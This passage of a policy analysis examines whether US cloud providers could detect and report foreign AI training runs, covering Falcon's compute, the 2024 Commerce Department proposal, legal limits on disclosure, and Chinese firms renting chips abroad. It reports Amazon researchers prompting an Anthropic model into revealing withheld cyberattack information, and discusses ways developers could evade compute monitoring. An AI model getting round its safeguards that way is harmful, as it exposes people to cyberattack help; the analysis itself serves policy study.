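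It is harder to say where the institute has trained its models since 2025. In a press release of 21 May that year, Amazon (2025) quoted an AWS executive who described the Falcon models as "trained on AWS infrastructure", but she was describing the whole series and did not name a 2025 model. A later family, Falcon-H1, has six versions with 0.5 to 34 billion parameters, according to HKU SPACE's *TII Falcon-H1 models now available on Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*. Amazon sells access to those models, but the institute could have trained them elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates is also acquiring large data centres of its own. Under a reporting rule, a report from Amazon would settle the question, but without one officials could not tell whether the institute had gone elsewhere or had trained only models too small for the rule to cover.

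### The same case at 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose that a Middle Eastern firm now wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, about 27 times the compute of Falcon 180B, and to finish in 90 days. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the firm needs

10²⁶ ÷ (90 × 86,400 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32,500 chips.

That is eight times as many as the institute used.

The table shows when Amazon could report the project and what the company could disclose. The timing is based on the assumption that the firm signs the contract 180 days before the chips are ready, trains the model at an even pace, and releases it 68 days after training ends, the shortest gap that fits the dates of Falcon 180B.

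| Stage | Days before release | What Amazon could report |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 338 | Who the customer is, how many chips it wants, when, and for what stated purpose |
| Capacity reservation | Between 338 and 158 | Where the chips are and how the network connects them |
| Start of the run | 158 | That the chips are busy; within days, that the job looks like training |
| Half the compute used | 113 | That the customer has used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
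| 80 per cent used | 86 | That the customer is close to 10²⁶ FLOP |
| End of the run | 68 | The total compute used |
| Release | 0 | Nothing that the public can't see |

**Contract.** Amazon could first warn the government at this stage, eleven months before the release, because the firm would have to negotiate an order of this size. If Amazon checked the customer's ownership, as Egan and Heim proposed, it could tell the government who owned the firm. It could not yet tell whether the firm would train a large model, because the same chips could serve an existing model to millions of users or run hundreds of smaller experiments.

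The developer may also contract for computing power in stages. The institute went from 384 chips to 3,136 and then 4,096, and its researchers had planned from the start to enlarge the cluster during training. A firm that did the same could sign a modest first contract and extend it later. Officials would then learn of the project early only if the rule covered extensions as well as new contracts.

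**Capacity reservation.** Amazon next sets aside the chips and connects them. A request for 32,500 chips on one fast network is much stronger evidence of training than a request for the same number spread over several regions, because a firm that only serves a model can use separate groups of chips. Amazon would also know which country the chips were in, which might not be America. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AWS and HUMAIN to Build a Full-Stack AI Ecosystem in Saudi Arabia* describes plans for an "AI Zone" where AWS would manage clusters suited to large-scale training.

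By this stage a report could show where and when the firm was probably about to start training a large model. This is the best time for a government to influence the project, because the firm has committed to it but has not yet produced anything. Officials could ask for an explanation or make the rental conditional on safety tests.

Once training starts, Amazon can check whether the pattern of use matches the stated purpose. Almazrouei and her co-authors explain that a large training run often consists of several jobs in a row, as engineers update the software or recover from faults. SageMaker bills each job separately. A monitoring system that measured single jobs could record several medium-sized ones and miss the total, so Amazon would have to add up each customer's usage.

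The date of any alert also depends on the utilisation that Amazon assumes. If it assumes 100 per cent, to be safe, its estimate reaches the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold on day 36. If it assumes Falcon 180B's 48 per cent, the estimate reaches the threshold on day 75. If it assumes Falcon 40B's 39 per cent, the run ends with the estimate just short of the threshold.

The government could still order Amazon to cut off access to the chips, but this may not stop the project. During training the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, so that it can resume after a fault. According to Almazrouei and colleagues, the full state of Falcon 180B takes up 3,600 gigabytes, which anyone with a one-gigabit connection could download in about eight hours. The researchers also designed their checkpoints so that they could resume training on a cluster of a different size. They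 did this for convenience, but a firm that expected trouble could use the same design to move a half-trained model to another provider. Amazon could block access to the copies in its own storage, but not to any that the firm had already downloaded. A cut-off on day 72 might therefore delay the firm by some weeks, while a refusal at the contract stage would leave it with no trained model.

If the firm publishes the model's parameters, as the institute did, anyone can download them and no government can recall them. If it keeps the model to itself, the deadline is the end of training rather than the release date. The warning at 50 per cent then comes 45 days before the deadline instead of 113, and the warning at 80 per cent comes 18 days before it instead of 86.

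None of these reports would cover the model's abilities or training data. The public learned that three-quarters of Falcon 40B's training text was English web pages, and 5 per cent was computer code, only because the institute chose to publish the figures.

### If the firm starts from someone else's model

Instead of training a model from scratch, the firm could download one that another developer has released and adapt it on computers rented from AWS. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes far less computing because the original developer has already done most of it.

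Falcon 180B became a candidate for this six days after its release, when *Fine-tune Falcon 180B with QLoRA and Flash Attention on Amazon SageMaker* (Schmid, 2023) explained how to adapt it on Amazon's own service. The method, QLoRA, compresses each parameter to 4 bits and trains only small additions to the model. Falcon 180B's compressed parameters occupy about 90 gigabytes, which fit comfortably on one machine with eight A100s.

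Suppose the firm adapts Falcon 180B with 100 million tokens of its own text. By the rule of thumb this takes at most

6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

and eight A100s at 40 per cent utilisation would finish in about 30 hours. The total is roughly a millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP. With a hundred times as much text, it would still be only about 0.01 per cent.

The first of the six conditions, that a powerful model requires a lot of compute, does not hold for this firm. Training Falcon 180B did take a lot of compute, but a different customer did that in an earlier year. The second and third conditions still hold, since the firm rents its chips and Amazon is an American company, but they do not help because Amazon would see only a small customer using one machine for a day or two. Software that recognises training might correctly label the job, but nobody would have a reason to look at it,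 because many customers fine-tune models.

Lowering the threshold enough to catch this firm would also bring in all of those customers. Matsakis considered whether the Commerce Department could look for signs other than the amount of compute, but objected that cloud companies would have to spy extensively on their customers to find them. She also quoted Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton University researcher, who pointed out that some harmful AI tools, such as facial recognition, need much less compute than large language models and would probably fall below any threshold.

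Fine-tuning can teach a model a specialised task or stop it from refusing certain requests, but it is unlikely to turn a mediocre model into one of the best in the world. The firm's results therefore depend mostly on the best model that other developers have released. A government can follow those releases without Amazon's help, but it can't easily find out who is adapting the models or for what purpose. Eight chips are also few enough for the firm to own, and Amazon would have no record of work done on the firm's own machine.

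## The 2024 US proposal to report foreign training runs

Amazon's engineers knew a great deal about Falcon, but no law required the company to tell the US government. On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a sufficiently large AI model.

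The proposal combined two presidential orders with different purposes. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It addressed foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets, then moved to new servers before investigators could catch up. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 dealt with AI in general. In one part of it, he directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models that could help with hacking.

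Because of this history, the rule covered large AI models that might be able to help with hacking and other malicious activity online, rather than all "powerful" models. These are called covered models for short.

### Checking the customer

Most of the rule dealt with identifying customers. It would have required every American provider to have a customer identification programme, a written set of know-your-customer checks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to manage the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, the people who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25 per cent of it.

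Providers could choose how to verify these details, as long as they could reasonably believe they knew who the customer was. They would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The full text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, would also require providers to file a certificate every year stating how many foreign customers they had failed to verify and describing the tools they used to detect a large training run.

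The rule would also have covered customers who rented through foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy American cloud capacity and sell it on. Resellers would have had to run the same checks, and the American provider would have had to make sure they did. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

Foreign subsidiaries were a bigger gap. Companies had told the Department of Commerce in 2021 that including them would go beyond Trump's order, and the department agreed that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not count as an American provider. A developer in Abu Dhabi that signed a contract with Amazon's American company would have been covered, but one that signed with a subsidiary incorporated abroad might not have been, unless the department treated the subsidiary as a reseller of its parent's computers.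 The United States would have given up part of the jurisdiction over its own cloud companies that early warning depends on.

### What triggers a report

The rule came with four worked examples. In the first, Corporation A, a foreign company, proposes to train a model on the computers of Corporation B, an American cloud provider, and the two sign an agreement. The model's technical specifications meet the department's conditions for a covered model. Corporation B must report the deal, even though Corporation A has not started training.

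In the second example, an American cloud company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for using the investor's computers. The investor must report the investment if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model.

In the third case, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign one. The rule doesn't cover the model as planned, but during training the American company finds reason to believe that the finished model will meet the rule's conditions, and must then report. The same provision applied to any contract change that made a covered model possible. It would have helped monitor customers like the Abu Dhabi institute, which enlarged its cluster in stages.

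In the fourth example, an American company trains a model for a foreign one on machines in a third company's building. The American company, not the building's owner, must report the training run.

All of these duties depended on what the provider knew. The department borrowed its definition of knowledge from export controls, where knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider that switched off its monitoring to avoid finding a training run could still have broken the rule.

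The proposed rule was less clear about what a provider should do if a customer ordered 32,500 chips and said they were for running a chatbot. It covered transactions that "could result" in the training of a covered model. Read literally, this includes almost any order of that size, because the same chips can be used to train a model or to run one. A narrower reading covers only cases like Corporation A's, in which the customer reveals its plans. The department asked the public which warning signs, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model. The answer would have determined whether the rule could catch developers who hid their plans or only those who disclosed them.

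The definition of training raised a similar problem because it included any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. Under this definition, a firm that fine-tunes a released model on one machine is training it. If the original developer had used enough compute for the model to be covered, the firm might also have fallen under the rule, but its cloud provider would have had no practical way to notice.

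### What the department would have learned, and when

A report would have identified the customer, with the same details as the identification programme, and described the training run. The description would have covered the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of AI chip, and how the developer protected the finished model from theft. The provider would also have had to list any incidents in the previous four years in which somebody gained unauthorised access to model parameters or source code.

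The proposal's list of required information left out the model's training data, number of parameters, purpose and any test of its abilities. The department could ask for more information about risks to national security, but a provider could only hand over what it had or could get from the customer.

The provider had 15 days to report a transaction after it took place or after the provider learned of it. If the customer rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller had 15 days to tell the provider, and the provider had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Answers to follow-up questions were due within another 15 days.

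These deadlines were short enough to give early warning. The Middle Eastern firm, for example, signs a contract 338 days before release and starts training 158 days before release. If the contract triggers the duty to report, the department hears of the project at least 323 days before release, or 165 days before training starts. Renting through a reseller shortens the warning by 15 days. If Amazon learns what the chips are for only from the traffic pattern of a training run, the report can arrive two weeks or more into the run.

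The penalties were large enough to matter to the largest cloud providers. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Heim and Egan estimated that renting the compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $350 million, so the fine could have reached $700 million. Deliberate violations could also have carried up to 20 years in prison.

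### The power to bar a customer

The Secretary of Commerce could have ordered providers to refuse certain foreign customers or impose conditions on them. An order could have covered a named person or company, or customers in a whole country. The secretary would first have had to consult other departments, including State, Defense and Justice, and publish a written finding. An order would have lapsed after 365 days unless the secretary extended it.

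The secretary could have used this power only with reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign company had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity or offering them to people who did, or that its country had a significant number of such users or sellers. Training a large model would not have been sufficient grounds.

The power would also have been slow to take effect. According to the text in AGORA, no provider would have had to act until 180 days after the finding, although the department's explanation of the rule gives 30 days. If the secretary had issued a finding against the Middle Eastern firm on the day the first report arrived, 323 days before release, a 180-day delay would have put the order into effect on day 15 of a 90-day training run. An eleven-week investigation before the finding would have delayed the order until after the run ended.

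After assessing a provider's compliance, the department could have recommended measures against the risk of a foreign customer training a covered model, or reviewed the transaction under separate rules on technology supply chains. But the proposal gave officials no quick and certain way to stop a training run, so the reports would have been valuable mainly as a source of information.

### Testing Falcon against the threshold

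The proposal did not say how large a model had to be for its training to be reported. The department planned to publish the technical conditions later and update them as technology changed. Until then, under Executive Order 14110, a model met the conditions if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and used a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second.

The institute trained the Falcon models before the order existed, but the published figures show how the order would have applied to them. The table uses the chips' peak speeds for 16-bit numbers.

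| Training run | Share of 10²⁶ FLOP | Cluster | Share of 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 0.24% | 384 A100s | 0.12% |
| Falcon 180B, June 2023 | 3.8% (whole run) | 3,136 A100s | 1.0% |
| Falcon 180B, largest cluster | 3.8% (whole run) | 4,096 A100s | 1.3% |
| Hypothetical firm, 90 days | 100% | 32,500 H100s | 32% |
| Heim and Egan's example, 60 days | 100% | 48,000 H100s | 47% |

Amazon would not have had to report any of the Falcon training runs under the proposal, because none came close to the threshold. The cluster that Amazon's blog described in June 2023 would have needed to be about a hundred times faster to qualify.

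The runs in the last two rows would not have met the speed requirement even if they had gone slightly over 10²⁶ FLOP. Meeting it takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, and a cluster of that size working at 40 per cent utilisation finishes 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A developer willing to take two or three months could therefore train a model above the compute threshold on a cluster below the speed threshold.

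This result depends on how the department would have counted speed. If it had used the H100's doubled speed for 8-bit numbers, both clusters would still have fallen short, the larger one narrowly. Nvidia advertises another doubling for calculations that skip zeros, and counting that would have put both clusters above the required speed. The department could have removed the problem by dropping the speed requirement for cloud customers when it set its own conditions.

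### Objections

The department had already heard several objections in 2021, when it published an advance notice about the customer checks in Trump's order and received 21 comments.

Most commenters expected compliance to be expensive. They reported that providers collected different information from new customers, though most asked for an email address and a means of payment. The Department of Commerce responded by letting each provider design checks to suit its size and risks, and by offering exemptions to providers with a good programme against abuse. The exemptions would not have covered reports on training runs.

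Most of this expense has little to do with early warning. Egan and Heim had proposed checking only the very few customers above a high compute threshold. The department wanted providers to check every foreign customer, even someone renting one small server, because that is all a hacker needs. A separate rule for large training runs would have been much cheaper, and providers would have had less reason to oppose it.

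Some commenters asked the department to respect European and Californian data-protection law. The department answered that the information it wanted was either unprotected or exempt, and it decided not to require national identification numbers.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes another privacy problem with the AI provisions. The rule defined a covered model partly by its capabilities but did not explain how to determine them, so a provider might have to look at the customer's data. *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, an analysis by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, also pointed out that providers would be responsible for deciding whether a customer might be training such a model. The department could have largely answered this objection by publishing a purely numerical test, and it did mention training compute as a possible condition.

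Commenters warned in 2021 that the threat of being cut off would drive foreign customers to companies based in other countries. The 2024 proposal required the commerce secretary to weigh the harm to American providers and legitimate business before barring anyone. This only partly addresses the concern, because customers may dislike being reported as much as being barred. A state-owned developer that wants to keep its plans from Washington has a reason to leave even if it doesn't fear losing access to chips.

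As training capable models takes less compute, a fixed compute threshold misses more of them. The Commerce Department planned to update its reporting conditions through interpretive rules, which would have been quick because US agencies can issue them without another round of public comment. But officials would still have needed to know which new models were dangerous and how much compute their training had taken, and each time they lowered the threshold, providers would have had to report more ordinary customers.

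Some commenters also doubted that identity checks would stop a competent evader. Lu lists the usual methods of evasion: false documents, stolen credentials, shell companies and projects split into pieces below the threshold. Splitting works poorly for a very large run because its chips need to share a fast network. A shell company is more likely to work, since it hides only the owner and leaves the run intact. The provider would then report a large training run under a misleading name, but officials would still know where to start looking.

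### After the order was revoked

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 but not his own 2021 order. A presidential notice from March 2025 records that revocation and continues the national emergency on which the 2021 order rests.

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the legal basis for requiring cloud providers to report foreign training runs. It also removed the interim threshold and the explicit instruction to regulate foreign resellers. The Commerce Department can still use the 2021 order to require identity checks and bar malicious customers.

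The Commerce Department does not appear to have made the 2024 rule final. AGORA still listed it as proposed in March 2025, and Lu called it a draft that autumn. In June 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill to let providers make voluntary reports, and one of its sponsors said it would bring about identity checks. The bill and the sponsor's description would have made little sense if the 2024 rule had been in force. Providers have no duties under the proposal today, because a proposed rule isn't binding until the agency makes it final.

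### What a provider may disclose without a rule

Without a reporting duty, a provider that notices a worrying training run may not be free to volunteer the information. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 applies to companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. It generally forbids them to disclose a customer's content to anyone, or a customer's records to an American government agency. A record of who rented 32,500 chips falls under the restriction on customer records.

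Under the act's exceptions, a provider may disclose records if the customer consents, if the provider has to protect its own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. A large training run does not normally meet any of these conditions. A provider could ask for consent in its contracts with very large foreign customers, though this would give those customers an early reason to choose another provider.

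Government agencies can also demand records with a subpoena or a court order, depending on the type of record. But they usually need to know which customer to ask about, so these demands are much less useful for discovering a developer the government doesn't know about than for investigating a suspect.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has the same limitation. Section 702 lets the government compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. A special court approves the procedures in advance. Intelligence agencies could use this power against a foreign developer that was already a target, and might learn things that billing records don't contain, such as what the model is for. They could not use it to ask a provider for a list of its largest foreign customers. Congress must also renew Section 702 periodically,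 and an extension passed in 2024 ran only until April 2026.

Constitutional law is a smaller obstacle to reporting than it may seem. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches only by the government or its agents. Lu compares cloud providers with internet companies that find images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires those companies to report the images but not to search for them, and several appeals courts have concluded that companies that search voluntarily are not government agents. Lu argues that the 2024 draft would have worked the same way, since it required providers to report what they knew but did not order them to monitor customers.

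That reading is plausible, but the draft put more pressure on providers than the comparison suggests. Providers would have had to report to the department each year the tools they used to detect large training runs, and they could not have used deliberate ignorance as a defence. A court might have seen this as effectively an instruction to search.

Even if a court treated the provider as a government agent, the customer's privacy protection would depend largely on the type of information. The Supreme Court decided in 1979 that people have no protected privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of purchased compute the same way. She thinks encrypted data and models are probably protected, because the customer took active steps to hide them, but no court has settled the question and the legal scholar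 Orin Kerr disagrees. By Lu's reasoning, the government could receive a customer's name and the size of its training run without a warrant, but would need one to inspect the encrypted data or model.

Lu makes a related argument based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Courts often allow mandatory disclosure of plain facts, such as hours of chip use. They may be stricter if a provider must give an opinion on whether a model could be used maliciously, and stricter still if it must write software to break its own encryption.

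Foreign developers may have weaker Fourth Amendment protection than Lu's general account implies. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico. A foreign company with few ties to the United States might also lack protection, although the case did not involve data stored on a server inside the country.

The more immediate obstacle is therefore the ban on disclosing records, which Congress can change. On 26 June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (IANS, 2026), the bill would allow providers to tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. Gottheimer said that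 companies needed legal clarity to report such customers. Moolenaar said the bill would "require" companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the reports as voluntary.

The bill would help in some cases that the 2024 proposal would have missed, because it relies on suspicion rather than a compute threshold. A provider could report a small job by a Chinese customer if it looked suspicious. But the bill would not have covered the Abu Dhabi institute unless officials counted the United Arab Emirates as an adversary, and even then, training a language model is not obviously misuse. Reporting would also be voluntary, which leaves the decision to a company that may lose a large customer by reporting it.

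### Amazon's warning about an Anthropic model

Two weeks before the bill appeared, on Thursday 11 June 2026, the chief executive of the cloud provider Amazon, Andy Jassy, warned senior White House officials about a weakness in Fable 5, according to media reports summarised in *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026). Fable 5 was a new American model from the AI company Anthropic and was already on the market. Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get it to reveal information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold.

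Accounts differ, so it is unclear whether Amazon volunteered a warning or answered a question from the government. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps the details private.

Anthropic and the government also disagree about what happened next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that Amazon had found a narrow way around the safeguards but hadn't defeated them altogether. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he had refused. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes to withdraw the model and hadn't been told of a security threat before then.

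By Friday evening the Commerce Department had used export controls to stop Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. The directive covered people abroad and non-citizens in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it had no option but to disable both models for everyone. Sacks said he hoped the company would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return.

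The government issued its directive about a day after the warning, far faster than the 2024 proposal would have allowed. But the warning came from Amazon researchers typing prompts into a finished model, rather than from the kind of monitoring the proposal envisaged. A company with no data centres could have run the same tests. Because the researchers reported their own results, the Stored Communications Act's limits on customer records would probably not have applied. The case shows that a cloud company can quickly get the attention of senior officials, but it provides no evidence that such a company can recognise a dangerous model during training.

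Amazon also stood to lose money if Anthropic had to withdraw its best product, because it had committed $8 billion to the company by the end of 2024, supplies it with computing power, and sells access to its models. But Amazon also develops competing models, called Nova, so it stood to gain as a competitor. None of the accounts Nolan collected establishes which interest, if any, influenced Jassy, and concern about the flaw is a sufficient explanation.

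The warning weakens the assumption that a provider will always protect a developer it has invested in. It also suggests that a provider might report a rival's model more readily than its own. Officials who receive such a report need to check it independently, and a day is very little time for that. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the same weakness, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on.

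Foreign governments and companies also lost access without having done anything themselves. Politicians in France and Britain responded by calling for AI that the United States could not switch off. Developers abroad who rent American chips could likewise want chips that the United States could not switch off.

A fixed reporting duty would at least have made a provider's motives less important. The second worked example in the 2024 proposal involved an American cloud provider that, much like Amazon, had a stake in a developer that used its computers. If the developer was foreign and its planned model met the threshold, the provider would have had to report the training run, whether it expected to gain or lose by doing so.

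## Chinese firms on rented American chips

Because the 2024 proposal never took effect, the public has learned about Chinese firms renting American chips mainly from journalists. The cases range from a university that spent $28,000 to an Alibaba subsidiary that paid billions. One case involves allegations of smuggling, but nobody has shown that the renting itself was illegal. Until the US government tightened its rules in November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could lawfully use one in a data centre abroad, including in the United States.

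### Small purchases through resellers

Shenzhen University, a public university in southern China, paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for an AWS account that gave it access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which the United States had banned from export to China. The university bought the account through a Chinese reseller, Yunda Technology, for an unspecified project. Chinese public bodies publish tender documents when they invite bids, and Reuters found the purchase in one from March 2024. Reuters had reviewed more than 50 such documents, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*.

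The review found eleven state-linked bodies that had sought restricted American technology through the cloud. The table draws on Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud for access*.

| Body | What it sought | Intermediary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS account with A100s and H100s | Yunda Technology | Bought |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | Xiamen Hanwei | Bought, but AWS denies that it used restricted chips |
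| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing for a language model | Not named | Lab says it did not buy |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | AWS account for using Anthropic's Claude 3 | Not named | Bought |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | OpenAI models through Azure | Wanted a Microsoft-authorised retailer | Unknown |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens of OpenAI models through Azure | Sichuan Province Xuedong | Supplied |
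| Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Hefei Advanced Computing Center | Awarded, cloud provider unknown |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | One server with eight A100s for four months | Shenzhen Yunbing | Bought |
| Tsinghua University | At least ten servers with eight A100s each | Beijing Parallel Technology | Awarded |
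| China Coal Research Institute | Four servers with A100s | Not named | Unknown |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three-year account with A100s | Inner Mongolia Tongfang | Awarded |

Most of these purchases were far too small to train a powerful model. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, Shenzhen University's money would buy 5,600 hours on an H100, or about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, which is less than a ten-thousandth of 10²⁶. Three of the eleven bodies wanted to use finished models rather than rent chips.

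The Fujian college paid 85,000 yuan, or roughly $12,000. At a dollar per chip-hour, that would pay for three hours on 4,000 A100s, about the number the Abu Dhabi institute used to train Falcon 180B. AWS told Reuters that nearly all of the money went on skills training and that the small cloud portion involved no restricted chips. Amazon presumably had to trace the account through the reseller to give this answer. It could evidently do so once a journalist had told it where to look, but the answer doesn't show whether it had checked before.

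The USTC institute's order was the exception, because its 500 servers would have held 4,000 A100s, enough to train a model like Falcon 180B if the institute rented them for several months. Reuters could not identify the cloud provider, which may not have been American. In May 2024, a month after a procurement document recorded the award, the US Commerce Department put the university on its Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members need a licence to receive American technology.

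### INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, obtained a much larger cluster in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises the Wall Street Journal investigation that made the deal public in November 2025. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian maker of AI servers, which sold 32 racks of them to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100, for a total of 2,304. Indosat had installed them in Jakarta by October 2025.

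The Journal's sources said that Aivres had found INF as a customer before Indosat bought the racks. They also said that representatives of Fudan University, where INF's founder runs an AI institute, took part in the negotiations. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, and INF, Indosat and Fudan were not on the Entity List. INF said it did no military research.

Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, argues that 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair for the very largest training runs, but it makes the cluster sound weaker than it is. A Blackwell chip in these racks can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, INF could in 90 days have used

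2,304 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is nearly five times the training compute of Falcon 180B but less than a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a rule with that threshold would not have covered such a run even if Indosat had been an American company.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

Two larger Chinese companies, Alibaba and TikTok's owner ByteDance, were also training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres by November 2025, according to two people with direct knowledge whom the Financial Times interviewed. OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* reports that such training had grown steadily since April, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. The companies lease data centres that non-Chinese firms own and run, according to a Russian summary of the same report,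 ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*.

The owners of rented chips can be very small. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia after finding customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. One director of a Malaysian family office put in $5 million. Some Chinese companies carried their data abroad on hard drives, which also meant there was no large upload from China that might have exposed them.

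Tencent, the Chinese gaming and social media company, gained access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese marketing-software firm that had recently moved into data centres. Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips* quotes a Financial Times report that one large customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the deal identified the customer as Tencent. Tan is therefore a little too definite when he credits Tencent with access to all 15,000.

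The newspaper's sources also named a Tokyo company, NowNaw, as an intermediary. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* reports that Datasection signed a first contract for $406 million in July 2025 and bought 5,000 chips for a site near Osaka, then signed a second contract for $800 million, to be fulfilled from Sydney.

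Datasection had already announced the size and location of the cluster, but not who would use it. Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* reports that Datasection was buying 1,250 servers with 10,000 chips for Sydney, and that its president said they would serve one of the world's largest cloud companies. Barron's got Tencent's name from a person who had heard it through business contacts in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection has not confirmed that Tencent is the customer.

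### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out from data centres in South-East Asia. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from the foreign business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. By November 2025 it had imported around 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, as reported by Thairath. That is almost three times as many chips as Heim and Egan's 60-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require, even if each were no faster than an H100. But Megaspeed divided the chips among several sites and customers.

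Alibaba was the largest of those customers, the Financial Times reported. In December 2026, Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, in a report carried by The Business Times as *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit*. The approvals cover $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, for 615 computing systems. Another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power.

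The approvals, as reported, do not give the number of chips, but the prices allow an estimate. Both entries work out at about $3.45 million a system, close to the $3.1 million that Indosat paid for each of its racks. If Apex's systems were also racks of 72 chips, the 440 systems contained about 31,700 chips. If connected in one place and run at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 37 days.

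Alibaba's financial tie to Megaspeed is well established. The Straits Times obtained corporate records showing that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment and other assets to Apex in June 2024 (*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). The pledge was still active in November 2026. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba had financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. The corporate records do not show who used the computing power, whether Chinese firms reached it remotely, or whether any hardware went to China.

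The financing matters because the law treated renting and buying differently. Megaspeed could rent chips to Alibaba, but US rules from 2023 restricted shipments of chips acquired on a Chinese company's behalf. A large prepayment secured on the equipment is somewhere between renting and buying. A person familiar with the payments, quoted in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, said such arrangements were common between data-centre firms and their customers.

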